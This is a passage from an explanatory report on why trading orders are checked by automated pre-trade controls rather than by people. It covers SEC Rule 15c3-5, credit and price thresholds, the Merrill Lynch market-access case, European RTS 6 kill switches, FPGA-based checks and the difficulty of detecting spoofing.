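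Speed did matter somewhat to these clients. According to Deutsche Börse's *25 Years of IPO*, brokers began placing their algorithms inside exchanges' data centres around 2006, partly because their customers wanted shorter delays. A child order waiting in the book is as exposed to sniping as a market maker's quote. But the broker could have let software cancel child orders while people approved new ones. With 39 seconds between orders, a five-second review would have been a nuisance at worst. Labour cost is enough to explain why nobody reviewed the new orders.

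Speed alone can also rule out human approval, even when there are few orders to check. Aquilina and colleagues found only about 70 races a day, or one every seven minutes, in the average stock in the FTSE 250, the index of the next-largest London companies. A single employee could easily read 70 orders a day, but a firm that waited for that employee to approve each order could not have won any of those races.

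For the busiest markets, both explanations apply and are hard to separate. Deutsche Börse HFT Exchange Knowledge Base's *Quick Reference* gives a volume of 1.25 billion requests a day on the group's trading system in April 2025, a volatile month. Reviewing them at five seconds each would take about 217,000 people working eight-hour days. Many of the requests only cancelled or changed earlier ones, and high-frequency firms send so many of these because they compete on speed, so the volume is partly a result of that competition. Splitting large orders to hide their size also adds requests, but it would make sense even if firms didn't compete on speed.

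Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Exchanges warned against relying on headline latency figures* that industry executives at an October 2026 webinar advised trading venues to look beyond those figures, because rising volumes and the move towards round-the-clock trading put more strain on their systems. Longer trading hours would also require night shifts if people had to review orders.

The history of the trading floors also fits the labour explanation better, since the NYSE and Nasdaq's dealers began automating the handling of small orders long before firms competed over microseconds. The first to compete on speed were human traders, including Nasdaq's SOES bandits and the Chicago traders with joysticks. Before software replaced them, these traders judged and sent each order themselves, but they had no time for a second person to check it.

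### Blocks and bonds

People continued to decide on individual trades for longer when trading large blocks of shares and some types of bonds. A fund that wants to sell two million shares can ask a dealer for a price on the whole block, and the dealer's trader considers who is selling, why, and how long it would take to resell the shares. Many corporate bonds go days without trading, and a customer commonly asks several dealers for quotes and waits, often for minutes.

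Speed matters less in these markets, but trades are also larger and fewer, so both explanations predict that people would keep approving them. A five-minute review at $100 an hour costs about $8. For a $20 million block, that is about 1/150 as much, relative to the sum traded, as a five-second look at a $2,200 child order. A mistake on the block would also cost far more.

Many bond dealers now let programs answer small, routine requests for quotes and leave large or unusual ones to people, although customers may allow the same time for both. The NYSE divided orders similarly in 1992, when most reached specialists through SuperDot but floor brokers still carried the large ones. If speed had decided which trades people handled, the size of the trades should not have mattered so much.

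### Could slower markets bring approval back?

Some exchanges and economists have tried to end the race for speed by changing how markets work. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update the prices of certain orders in its book before a fast trader can take advantage of the old prices.

Budish and his co-authors proposed a larger change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then execute all matching orders at a single price. Arriving earlier in the interval would give an order no advantage, so firms would compete on price. The 2015 article suggests an auction every tenth of a second, while a 2013 draft suggested one every second.

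Either design might make trading cheaper for investors, but the delays are much too short for a person to review an order, even if the review took only five seconds.

| Event or delay | Duration | How many fit into a five-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Head start disputed at Eurex | Up to 6.4 nanoseconds | About 780 million |
| Reaction of the fastest Eurex traders, 2025 | 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds | More than 40 million |
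| Average London race, 2015 | 79 microseconds | About 63,000 |
| IEX's delay | 350 microseconds | About 14,000 |
| Batch auction interval, 2015 proposal | 0.1 seconds | 50 |
| Pressing a button when a light comes on | 0.2 to 0.25 seconds | 20 to 25 |
| Batch auction interval, 2013 draft | 1 second | 5 |

IEX would have to make its delay about 14,000 times longer to cover the review. Even then, the delay would protect a slow firm only if the firm could change or withdraw its order while faster rivals waited.

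With auctions every tenth of a second, a firm whose computers are 100 microseconds slower than its rivals' is at a disadvantage only if news breaks in the last 100 microseconds before an auction. That is a thousandth of the interval, so the difference in speed hardly matters. But if a person takes five seconds to approve each order, 50 auctions go by between the decision and the order's arrival, and any news in that time makes the order out of date. In a letter to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim wrote that frequent batching "respects the limits of computers". Allowing time for human approval would require much longer intervals. If auctions took place once a minute, about 8% of news would still arrive during the five-second review. With ten minutes between auctions, the figure would fall below 1%, but investors might have to wait ten minutes to trade.

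Longer intervals would not remove the labour cost either. A firm that posts a bid and an offer in 1,000 stocks has 2,000 orders to approve for each auction. For all of them to be no more than five seconds old at the auction, it would need 2,000 people working at once. The NYSE's remaining floor brokers do their most useful work in its opening and closing auctions, which are six and a half hours apart.

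## SEC Rule 15c3-5 and the end of unchecked market access

In 2009, brokers let some of the most active traders in US shares send orders to exchanges without any checks, avoiding even the short delay of automated ones. SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, ended this practice in 2011. It requires brokers to run automated checks on orders before they reach a market, but lets the brokers choose the limits.

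### Trading under a broker's identifier

US exchanges admit only broker-dealers, and people who work for them, as members. A hedge fund that wants to send its own orders therefore has to use a member's identifier, the code that shows which firm is responsible for an order. The SEC's release adopting the rule describes two ways to do this. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's trading systems, so the broker can check them before they reach the exchange. With sponsored access, the orders bypass those systems and go to the exchange either directly or through an outside technology company.

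Sponsored orders may still go through a filter, such as one the technology company runs. If nothing on the route can reject an order, traders call the arrangement unfiltered or naked access. The broker is legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, but with unfiltered access it might not know what a customer was doing and could not stop it. Some brokers took the customer's word that it had its own controls.

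Customers wanted unfiltered access mainly for speed. Craig (2016), a product manager at the trading software company Fidessa, recalls in *Checking the Unchecked* that many preferred it because a broker's systems could slow their orders down. In the London trading races of 2015, the winner led by an average of 79 microseconds, so even a 100-microsecond check could have made a firm lose a typical race.

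Customers also wanted access through a broker's identifier because it could help them keep their strategies confidential and save on commissions. Exchanges charge lower fees to members that trade a lot, so several small firms trading under one broker's identifier could earn a discount that none of them would get alone. That discount doesn't depend on skipping checks, although some firms later cited it in arguing against the rule.

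Nobody seems to have known exactly how common unfiltered access was. The research firm Aite Group produced the most often quoted estimate, which reached the press in December 2009. It put sponsored access at 50% of average daily trading volume in US shares and unfiltered access at 38%. Lime Brokerage, in a letter to the SEC, gave a range of 10% to 38% for unfiltered access and thought it probably made up a much larger share of orders than of trades. A Nasdaq executive had said in February 2009 that sponsored access could exceed 15% of that exchange's volume. That is hard to reconcile with 50% for the whole market, so the 38% is better read as the top of the range. The SEC used the 38% figure in its reasoning and offered no count of its own.

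### Two minutes and $720 million

The SEC illustrated the danger with the faulty algorithm described earlier. It sends 1,000 orders a second, a rate taken from an earlier Lime letter, and each order is worth $6,000 (300 shares at $20). If nobody notices for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The $720 million is the total value of the orders, not a loss. But if they were all purchases and all of them traded, a 1% fall in the price while the shares were being resold would cost the customer $7.2 million, and the broker would have to pay whatever the customer couldn't. Under the SEC's definition, a small broker-dealer has at most $500,000 of capital, and the algorithm would send orders worth that much in less than a tenth of a second. A pre-trade control with a $10 million threshold would reject the 1,667th order, about 1.7 seconds after the fault began.

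The SEC (2010) also listed past incidents when it proposed the rule. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for one yen each. Exchange rules did not allow the firm to cancel the resulting trade. On September 30, 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from a single firm briefly pushed Google's share price down by 93%. Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million in September 2009 after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits.

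Mizuho's mistake was a typing error that could happen with any form of access. The Southwest case is better evidence for automated checks, because the exchange sent alerts during the trading but Southwest's staff did not react in time. The other broker kept trading for the rest of the day.

Existing rules were weak or covered only one market. Guidance from the NYSE and FINRA was mostly advisory. In January 2010 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule requiring brokers to control the risks of direct and sponsored access, but Nasdaq later postponed it. The rule also applied only to trading on Nasdaq, so a customer who disliked the checks could have sent orders to another exchange.

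The SEC published its own proposal on January 26, 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash of May 6, when US share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and then recovered. The crash therefore can't have prompted the proposal. Craig thinks it made the SEC move faster, which is plausible, but the SEC adopted the rule largely as proposed on November 3. Brokers had until July 14, 2011, to comply.

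### The rule, clause by clause

Paragraph (a) defines market access broadly enough to include a broker's trading for itself and its ordinary trading for customers, as well as direct and sponsored access. The rule covers shares, options, bonds and other securities, but not futures. The SEC estimated that it would apply to about 1,375 broker-dealers. Several commenters wanted a narrower rule aimed at unfiltered access, but the SEC answered that errors and breached limits are possible whenever a broker trades on an exchange.

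Paragraph (b) requires each of these firms to keep a written system of controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. This standard lets a retail broker and a broker serving high-frequency traders use different controls.

Paragraph (c)(1) covers financial risk and requires two kinds of check:

- The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and reject orders that would exceed them. Where appropriate, it must also set narrower thresholds, for example for one security or one industry.
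- It must reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

One of the SEC's examples shows why a firm needs a price check as well as a credit threshold. Someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 types an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit threshold can't distinguish them, and only a comparison with the market price reveals the mistake. In the $720 million example, each order looks normal in price and size, so the firm has to notice the repetition or the growing total.

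Paragraph (c)(2) covers legal requirements. Software must stop orders that fail requirements a firm has to meet before entering them, such as observing trading halts or locating shares to borrow before a short sale. It must also stop orders in securities that the customer or the broker may not trade. Only people the broker has approved may use the trading systems, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The staff can look for manipulation later, since detecting it usually requires examining a pattern of trades.

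Paragraph (d) puts all these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy software from an outside company or use an exchange's filters, but it has to investigate whether they work, and only the broker can decide to change the settings. It may not rely on software that the customer designed, built or maintains. Lime had asked whether a broker could buy a customer's risk system, lock the customer out and use it to monitor that customer's trading. The SEC insisted on technology developed independently of the customer, because customers would otherwise be policing themselves. Customers may still add stricter controls of their own.

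The final rule makes one exception to paragraph (d). If the customer is a broker-dealer and knows the end investor better, the two firms can agree in writing that the customer will perform some of the regulatory checks. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *A Return to Modesty*, notes that the exception does not cover the financial controls. The broker providing access remains responsible for any checks it delegates.

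Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and keep a record of the review. The chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

### Why the check comes before the trade

The automation requirement follows from the wording of (c)(1). A firm can "prevent the entry" of an order only before the order reaches the market, and at 1,000 orders a second only software can do that in time. The SEC therefore concluded that financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis". Even a broker that handles 20 orders a day and has a clerk read each one needs an automated check.

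Goldman Sachs proposed counting only completed trades towards a threshold, so that the broker would block new orders and cancel open ones once those trades exceeded it. The SEC rejected this because a firm can take on exposure very quickly by sending orders. If trade reports arrived one second late, the algorithm in the example would have sent another $6 million of orders in the meantime. Open orders are also a risk because they may trade before the broker can cancel them.

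Counting every open order in full can greatly overstate a market maker's exposure. Suppose a market maker has a threshold of $1 million and $5 million of open orders, of which about 4% normally trade. The orders total five times the threshold, but the likely exposure is only $200,000. In the final rule, the SEC let brokers discount open orders using a reasonable model of how many will trade, provided they keep checking the model's accuracy.

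Market makers probably could not have kept quoting without this concession, but it weakens the check when it matters most. Past execution rates reflect normal trading, whereas a faulty algorithm that pays whatever sellers ask may have nearly all its orders filled. A model based on a 4% execution rate would then count only about a twenty-fifth of the exposure.

### What the comment letters objected to

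The SEC received 47 comment letters, and nearly all supported the rule's aim. Most objections were about who would bear the costs.

A committee of the American Bar Association warned that the added latency would make some small firms' trading algorithms useless. Jane Street, a trading firm, argued that small firms relied on sponsored access to compete with larger ones, because they couldn't afford their own fast connections and needed the fee discounts that came from trading under a shared identifier. It said that without sponsored access, some would leave the market, reducing liquidity because others would have fewer orders to trade against.

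The SEC conceded that the rule would probably increase latency, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, and might lead small brokers to merge. But it said that it would not allow brokers of any size to offer unfiltered access, and that protecting the market justified these effects. It didn't estimate how much liquidity would be lost or how many accidents the rule would prevent, so its decision rested on a judgment about priorities.

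Deutsche Bank feared that a broker could break the rule by failing to set narrow enough thresholds, since the text requires them "where appropriate". ITG, another broker, questioned why they were needed on top of a total limit. The SEC answered that the wording was meant to give firms flexibility and that each should assess its own business and customers. That was a reasonable defence of a rule covering 1,375 very different firms, but it gave Deutsche Bank no way to know in advance whether its thresholds would comply. Craig remembers that brokers were afterwards afraid to spend heavily on systems the SEC might reject.

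The ban on duplicate orders was hard to apply because an algorithm buying 500,000 shares in pieces may intentionally send the same 300-share order hundreds of times. The NYSE asked the SEC to drop the requirement or let brokers judge duplicates by each customer's usual activity, and SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, worried that genuine orders would be rejected. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to take the customer's trading patterns into account. It added in a footnote that the check for a high-frequency trader might well be less strict than one for retail investors.

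Some commenters thought exchanges should run certain checks, because an exchange could treat all incoming orders alike. The SEC allowed brokers to use exchanges' tools but kept the responsibility with the broker, which has to pay if a customer's trades go wrong.

Estimates of the cost of the technology differed enormously.

| Source of the estimate | To set up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, average firm | $51,000 | $47,300 |
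| SEC, firm building a system from nothing | About $270,000 | No separate figure |
| ConvergEx, a broker | About $750,000 | More than $1 million if bought from vendors |
| Pershing, a clearing firm | No separate figure | $500,000 to $1 million |
| Wedbush, a broker | No separate figure | More than $2 million |

The SEC said its average was low because it expected 95% of firms to need only an upgrade, which would take about two weeks. This accounts for much of the gap, but even its figure for a new system is little more than a third of what ConvergEx expected to pay. The commenters had a reason to estimate high, since they would have to pay these costs. Including legal and compliance work, the SEC estimated the total for all firms at about $114 million initially and $113 million a year after that.

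### Does a common minimum work?

The strongest argument for a rule covering every broker was about competition. Some brokers had refused to offer unfiltered access because they thought it too dangerous. The SEC believed that, without a rule, competition could force them to offer it anyway, because customers who cared about speed would move to brokers that did.

Suppose two equally fast trading firms compete for the same orders, and a risk check takes 10 microseconds. If only one firm's broker runs the check, that firm loses every race. If both brokers run it, each firm wins half the races, as it would if neither did. The check puts a firm at a disadvantage only while its rivals can avoid it, so a rule that applies to everyone nearly eliminates the disadvantage. Wedbush used this reasoning in its letter, arguing that filters on all orders would remove the difference in speed and encourage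 firms to use them.

The rule stops brokers from competing by skipping checks altogether, but they can still compete on how long the checks take. A broker whose checks take 5 microseconds has an advantage over one whose checks take 10. This is harmless if the faster broker has better engineers. But every additional check takes time, so brokers serving the fastest traders have a reason to run only the checks the rule requires, even though the SEC called its list a baseline and said firms might want to do more.

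Brokers could also compete by setting loose thresholds, which block fewer orders, because customers dislike having orders blocked. Craig remembers brokers asking whether they could adjust their limits for a big client with a massive order. A loose threshold wouldn't make a broker faster, because software compares an order with $1 billion as quickly as with $10 million.

A threshold can be so loose that it has no effect. The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example sends $6 million of orders a second, so it would take 167 seconds to reach a $1 billion credit limit. All $720 million of the orders it sends in two minutes would pass the credit check. The check for duplicates might catch them, but the SEC allows a more tolerant version for high-frequency traders, the customers most likely to send 1,000 orders a second.

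The rule sets no maximum threshold but requires thresholds to be "appropriate". The SEC expects a broker to support its choice by researching each customer's finances and trading patterns, recording its decision and adjusting the threshold when circumstances change. A broker that gave a $1 billion threshold to a fund with $5 million would struggle to explain this to an examiner. The same threshold would be easy to defend for a customer that trades $800 million on a busy day, but an accidental order that stayed within it would still get through.

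Brokers are liable for their customers' trades, which also gives them a reason to limit risk. They were just as liable in 2009, when many had no checks at all. This incentive may work better now, because tightening a threshold no longer slows a broker's customers, and the broker loses only the orders it blocks. Still, a broker's losses are limited to its capital, and the SEC was partly concerned about damage to everyone else.

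Enforcement tends to come after something has gone wrong. The first case under the rule, for example, followed Knight Capital's losses in 2012. An examiner can easily establish that a broker has no check, or that a customer controls the check, but would find it much harder to show that a limit should have been $50 million instead of $200 million. The rule's common minimum therefore probably works well against missing checks but much less well against weak ones.

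The rule also lets some trading firms control their own risk checks. Paragraph (d) prevents customers from doing this, but not brokers trading their own money. The Bar Association's committee expected some algorithmic traders to register as broker-dealers so that they would not have to go through another firm's systems. A firm that does this and becomes an exchange member must run the same checks, but it sets the thresholds for its own trading.

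Craig reports that smaller brokers won business once the few large brokers offering unfiltered access had to stop. This fits the common-minimum argument, but Craig was writing to promote Fidessa, which sold software to those smaller brokers. His account also does not refute Jane Street's warning, which was about small firms that used sponsored access, not brokers that sold it.

### The people left in the rule

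Rule 15c3-5 does not require a person to approve orders. People set the thresholds, decide who may use the trading systems, receive reports of trades and review the controls each year. The broker's staff can also change a customer's credit limit during the day. The SEC suggested that firms might want an early warning when a customer approaches a threshold, so someone has time to act before the software starts rejecting orders.

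That power to change a limit is the closest the rule comes to per-order approval. If a customer's large order would exceed the limit, an employee can look at the order, call the customer and raise the limit. But the higher limit also lets through later orders that nobody has looked at, unless the employee lowers it again. The British rules described earlier instead require a firm to authorise the specific trade.

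In its cost estimates, the SEC expected an average firm to spend ten hours of staff time setting its initial credit and capital thresholds, split equally between a compliance lawyer and a compliance manager. At a firm with 100 customers, that is six minutes per customer, which is not long to study a customer's business, finances and trading patterns. These decisions replace the judgment that a broker once made about every order. The estimate was an average that assumed most firms already had thresholds, so a firm starting from nothing would presumably need much longer.

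The chief executive was to spend five hours a year on the certification. The SEC valued this time at $4,055 an hour, making it more than half of the average firm's yearly legal and compliance cost. One broker, Lek Securities, objected that chief executives are rarely specialists in risk software and would have to hire consultants at $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC replied that compliance staff would do most of the work and the chief executive would review it. The certification therefore mainly makes a senior person answerable for the controls. It may well lead chief executives to ask more questions, but it does not show that they understand the answers.

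### Proposed changes in 2026

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611, the part of Regulation NMS that protects displayed quotes from trade-throughs. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the rules that would have to change as a result. *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as a conforming amendment, needed because Rule 15c3-5 refers to Rule 611.

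Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, includes an exception for brokers that route orders from one exchange to another. When another exchange displays a better price, an exchange may use a routing broker to send the order there. Because the customer's broker has just checked the order, the routing broker can skip most of the controls and must check only for erroneous and duplicate orders. The exception applies only to routing that complies with Rule 611 or a similar plan for options.

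If the SEC repeals Rule 611, the stock half of the exception will refer to a rule that no longer exists. The options half could stay, because the proposal doesn't change the options plan. Exchanges might keep routing orders to better prices voluntarily, which would raise the question of whether their routing brokers had to run the full set of checks. In 2010 the SEC required the full set for routing done for any purpose other than complying with Rule 611 or the options plan, reasoning that the routing broker might be making new decisions.

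The SEC accepted comments on the repeal until August 17, 2026. In October, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

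## How automated pre-trade limits work and what they miss

Rule 15c3-5 specifies the kinds of order a US broker must reject but lets the broker design the checks. Most designs use the order's sender, security, price and size, along with what the sender has already bought, sold or offered that day.

### The check as an algorithm

A broker can arrange the tests in various ways. In this version, the software rejects an order as soon as one of the following is true:

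1. The sender is not on the broker's list of approved people and programs.
2. The security is on a list that the customer or the broker may not trade.
3. The price is too far from a reference price, such as the last trade.
4. The order is for too many shares or too much money.
5. The sender has repeated the same order too often in a short time, or has sent too many messages per second.
6. The order would take the customer's exposure above the credit threshold.

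The sixth test needs a running total. The order passes if

P + Σ qᵢ·vᵢ + v_new ≤ T

The software starts with P, the value of the position the customer already holds. For each open order, it multiplies the order's value, vᵢ, by its estimated chance of trading, qᵢ, and adds the result to P. It then adds the full value of the new order, v_new, and compares the total with the threshold, T.

Suppose a customer has a threshold of $10 million, holds $8.6 million of shares and has $5 million of open purchase orders, each with a 20% chance of trading. The exposure is $8.6 million plus 20% of $5 million, or $9.6 million. The broker allows prices within 5% of the reference price, which is $20 for both stocks in the table. It limits each order to 50,000 shares or $1 million. The customer then sends one of three orders, all of which pass the first, second and fifth tests.

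| | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Buy 10,000 shares of a large company at up to $20.05 | Buy 30,000 shares of the same company at up to $20.00 | Buy 9,000 shares of a small company at up to $20.90 |
| Distance from reference price | 0.25% | None | 4.5% |
| Value | $200,500 | $600,000 | $188,100 |
| Exposure with the new order | $9,800,500 | $10,200,000 | $9,788,100 |
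| Result | Passes | Rejected | Passes |

Order B is a sensible order from a customer who has run out of credit. Order C is a mistake because the customer wanted the shares bought gradually over the day, but a trader chose the wrong setting and sent the whole order at once. Only about 12,000 of the small company's shares trade on a normal day, so the order uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price towards $20.90. If it fills at an average of $20.50, the customer pays $4,500 more than at the reference price. None of the six tests compares the order with the stock's normal volume or with the customer's instructions.

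The exposure figure is only an estimate. If the market falls and all $5 million of the open orders trade, the customer will hold about $13.6 million of shares, although the software never calculated a total above $10 million.

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows one exception to automated checks. If a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person, a manual check is enough. Once anyone enters the order into an electronic system to complete the trade, the automated checks apply.

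### One credit limit at five exchanges

A broker that relies on checks run by the exchanges has a separate running total at each one. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1,000,000 credit limit and access to five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it can't raise the limit at one exchange on the grounds that the customer has unused credit at another.

Suppose the customer has used only $100,000 at the second exchange, so the broker raises the limit at the first to $300,000. The second exchange's software still accepts orders up to $200,000, so the customer could now reach $1.1 million in total. The broker therefore has to assume that the customer has used the full limit everywhere else. It could presumably keep the total at $1 million by cutting the second limit to $100,000 and then raising the first, but it would have to do so before the order arrived.

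If a customer's $1 million limit is split into fixed limits of less than $300,000 at each exchange, a customer who has not traded all day still cannot buy $300,000 of stock at the exchange with the best price. A single central check would let the customer use the whole $1 million at any exchange. But every order would have to pass through that check, which adds delay if the check and the exchange are in different buildings.

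The SEC's staff say that only orders for securities sent to exchanges and similar venues have to count towards a customer's limit. A customer with a $5 million limit can therefore buy futures, or trade shares directly with a dealer, without using any of it. The broker should consider this trading when it sets the limit, but its software does not have to add it to the customer's exposure.

### Choosing the number

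Tightening a limit stops more mistaken orders but also blocks more good ones. The best limit minimises the combined cost of both errors, given how often each happens and how much it costs. The figures below are invented. They assume ten mistaken orders reach the check each month, blocking a good order costs the firm $50 in staff time and delay, and a mistake that gets through costs $10,000, of which the firm pays $1,000 and other people pay the rest.

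| Maximum order size | Good orders blocked per month | Mistakes let through per month | Total cost | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 shares | 2,000 | 1 | $110,000 | $101,000 |
| 20,000 shares | 200 | 3 | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 100,000 shares | 5 | 8 | $80,250 | $8,250 |

The middle limit is best overall, but the loosest is cheapest for the firm. Even a careful firm can therefore choose a limit that is too high if it counts only its own costs.

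A limit expressed in shares also affects different stocks very differently. Shen notes that prices of thinly traded stocks react strongly when buyers and sellers are out of balance. A large firm may trade tens of thousands of securities, so Shen suggests grouping similar ones and giving each group its own risk controls. Trading patterns also change on certain days, such as when index funds adjust their holdings, and a limit fitted to ordinary days could then block many sound orders.

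One solution is to set the maximum order size as a share of the stock's average daily volume. With a 10% limit, the software would have rejected Order C, because 9,000 shares is 75% of a normal day's trading. The firm could still accept an order for 9,000 shares of a stock that trades millions of shares a day.

### Limits that blocked almost nothing

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, had all the usual checks. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the case, lists four hard blocks, which covered order size, order value, price and duplicate orders. Senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds. In July 2011, most orders from the unit serving institutional investors faced a value limit of $250 million and a size limit that ranged from 5 million to 25 million shares.

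Merrill Lynch set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that traded only around 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). The software would therefore block an order only if it exceeded about 63 days of normal trading. The SEC found that Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

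In September 2012, a Merrill trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market at once instead of spreading it over the day, and the price rose 4% in under two seconds. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99%, also in under two seconds. Both customers apparently wanted to trade that many shares, so a person checking the quantity against the customer's instructions would have found nothing wrong. Both orders were also far below the unit's lowest size limit. After the investigation began, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which would have stopped either order.

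Merrill periodically reviewed its controls and concluded that they were working as expected. They worked in the narrow sense that the software would presumably have rejected an order for 26 million shares, but Merrill did not consider in these reviews whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful.

Merrill agreed to a $12.5 million penalty, then the largest under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016) reports a total of $15.5 million, including fines from exchanges. The case shows a regulator can punish a firm for weak limits as well as missing ones, but these limits were extremely weak, and the penalty came more than two years after the last disruption.

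Similar faults persist. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, describes firms that had set credit, capital or error limits at levels unreasonable for their business, or could not document why they chose them. The 2022 chapter of the same name also described firms that could not justify their thresholds. Neither chapter gives the number of firms, so they don't show how common the problem is.

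Some firms in the 2026 findings excluded whole types of order from their price checks, including limit-on-close orders, which trade only in the closing auction. An investor who needs to trade in that auction may deliberately set a limit well away from the current price, and a price check would block many such orders. Excluding them prevents this, but it also means the check can't catch a typing error in one of them.

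Other firms used tools from vendors or exchanges without understanding how they worked, or let an exchange choose the thresholds. An exchange can tell what a normal order in a stock looks like, but not how much a particular customer can afford to lose. FINRA also found firms that relied on separate systems without adding up the results, for example when one customer sent excessive messages through different connections. This is the same problem as the split credit limit, except that these firms had not divided the total between the systems in advance.

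Some firms also raised a customer's threshold temporarily during the day without requiring approval or making sure that it later returned to its old value. FINRA recommends that firms review any automatic process for restoring the old limit and test whether their hard blocks work. For soft blocks, it wants staff to record why they released an order and a supervisor to review those reasons.

### The European list and the kill switch

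The European regulation on algorithmic trading, which the industry calls RTS 6, specifies the checks a firm needs in more detail than the SEC's rule does. The FCA's version requires price collars (the price band in the third test), a maximum order value, a maximum order volume and a maximum number of messages. The SEC's rule covers price, size and duplicates but has no separate message limit. RTS 6 does not mention duplicates, but its message limit and its automatic shut-off after repeated executions address much the same fault. RTS 6 also applies to all financial instruments, including futures, which the SEC's rule leaves out.

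RTS 6 requires a firm to base its market and credit limits on factors including its capital, its strategy and how long it has traded by algorithm, and to adjust them as prices and liquidity change. It does not set numerical limits. A firm with Merrill's limits would have found it hard to meet the adjustment requirement.

European trading venues must also run checks. Under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, each venue must have its own price collars, maximum order value and maximum order volume for every instrument. The exchange may therefore still reject an order that passes a firm's loose limit. But those three checks do not cover the sender's exposure, which also depends on its trades elsewhere.

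RTS 6 also requires a kill switch for cancelling open orders, and Rule 15c3-5 has no equivalent clause. To cancel only some of them, a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. If one of its 40 algorithms goes wrong and the firm cannot tell the orders apart, it must either cancel them all or search for the bad ones while they can still execute.

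Cancelling all of a firm's open orders can be harmful. A market maker that has just bought shares may have an open order to sell futures against them, and the kill switch would cancel that order and leave the firm exposed to a fall in price. If the firm supplies many of the quotes in a stock, withdrawing them all also makes trading harder for everyone else. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and to have a policy on using the kill switch and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does.

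### Checks on a programmable chip

Critics of Rule 15c3-5 had complained that pre-trade checks delayed orders. Vendors reduced the delay by moving the checks from software to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a firm can reconfigure after manufacture. The trade publication A-Team Insight dates the first products that ran pre-trade checks this way to the late 2000s. An FPGA can check an order's price, size and value against their limits at the same time, and the delay is nearly the same for every order.

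That delay equals the number of steps in the chip's circuit divided by its clock speed, as *FinHardBench* explains. If a risk check adds ten steps to a chip running at 250 million steps a second, it adds 40 nanoseconds. All the steps share one clock, which can run only as fast as the slowest step allows. If a more complicated check forces the designer to reduce the clock to 200 million steps a second, a 50-step circuit takes 250 nanoseconds instead of 200. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer simple comparisons with fixed limits.

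The available speed figures come from companies that sell the chips. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* gives NanoSpeed's figure of under 60 nanoseconds for a product that checks orders. A-Team Insight's *NanoSpeed Cuts Trading Latency with FPGA Based Nano-Gateway* describes a later product that supposedly took under 220 nanoseconds to check a client's order and get it to an exchange, and let the firm change limits while the product was running. These products are old, and the best current ones are probably faster.

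An executive at Fixnetix, another vendor, said that having to choose between speed and risk control was "a thing of the past" (Flanagan, 2012). This is close to true for most trading. A 60-nanosecond check takes less than a thousandth of the winner's average lead in the London races of 2015. But the fastest firms on Eurex now take at most 43 nanoseconds in their own equipment, so the check would more than double their reaction time.

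A designer could try to avoid the delay by starting to send an order while the check is still running, then corrupting the message if the order fails the check. The SEC's staff do not allow this, nor do they allow sending the order and cancelling it immediately. The check has to finish before the order enters the market, so even a check run on a chip adds some delay.

### Intent, accumulation and other firms

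Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places large orders but doesn't intend to let them trade. Suppose a trader wants to buy a stock quoted at $20.00 and places several large sell orders just above that price. Other traders think many shares are for sale and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys at $19.97 and cancels the sell orders. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) explains that spoofers often spread such orders over several prices within milliseconds, and that this manipulation is hard to detect because it looks legal.

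Each of a spoofer's orders can have a normal price and size. The exposure formula may even make spoofing easier, because a model based on past trading gives a low weight to orders that rarely trade, so the spoofer's large sell orders use up very little credit.

A stricter size limit would not solve this, because honest market makers also post large orders at several prices and cancel most of them. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) warns that detection rules based only on an order's size and distance from the best price can produce false alarms. Its proposed method flags an order of at least $4,500 if a model of the order book indicates that a spoofer would gain from placing it, but an honest trader could place the same order. The method is also less reliable when the trader decided to manipulate the price only after placing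 the genuine order, and it does not cover spoofing in one asset to profit in another.

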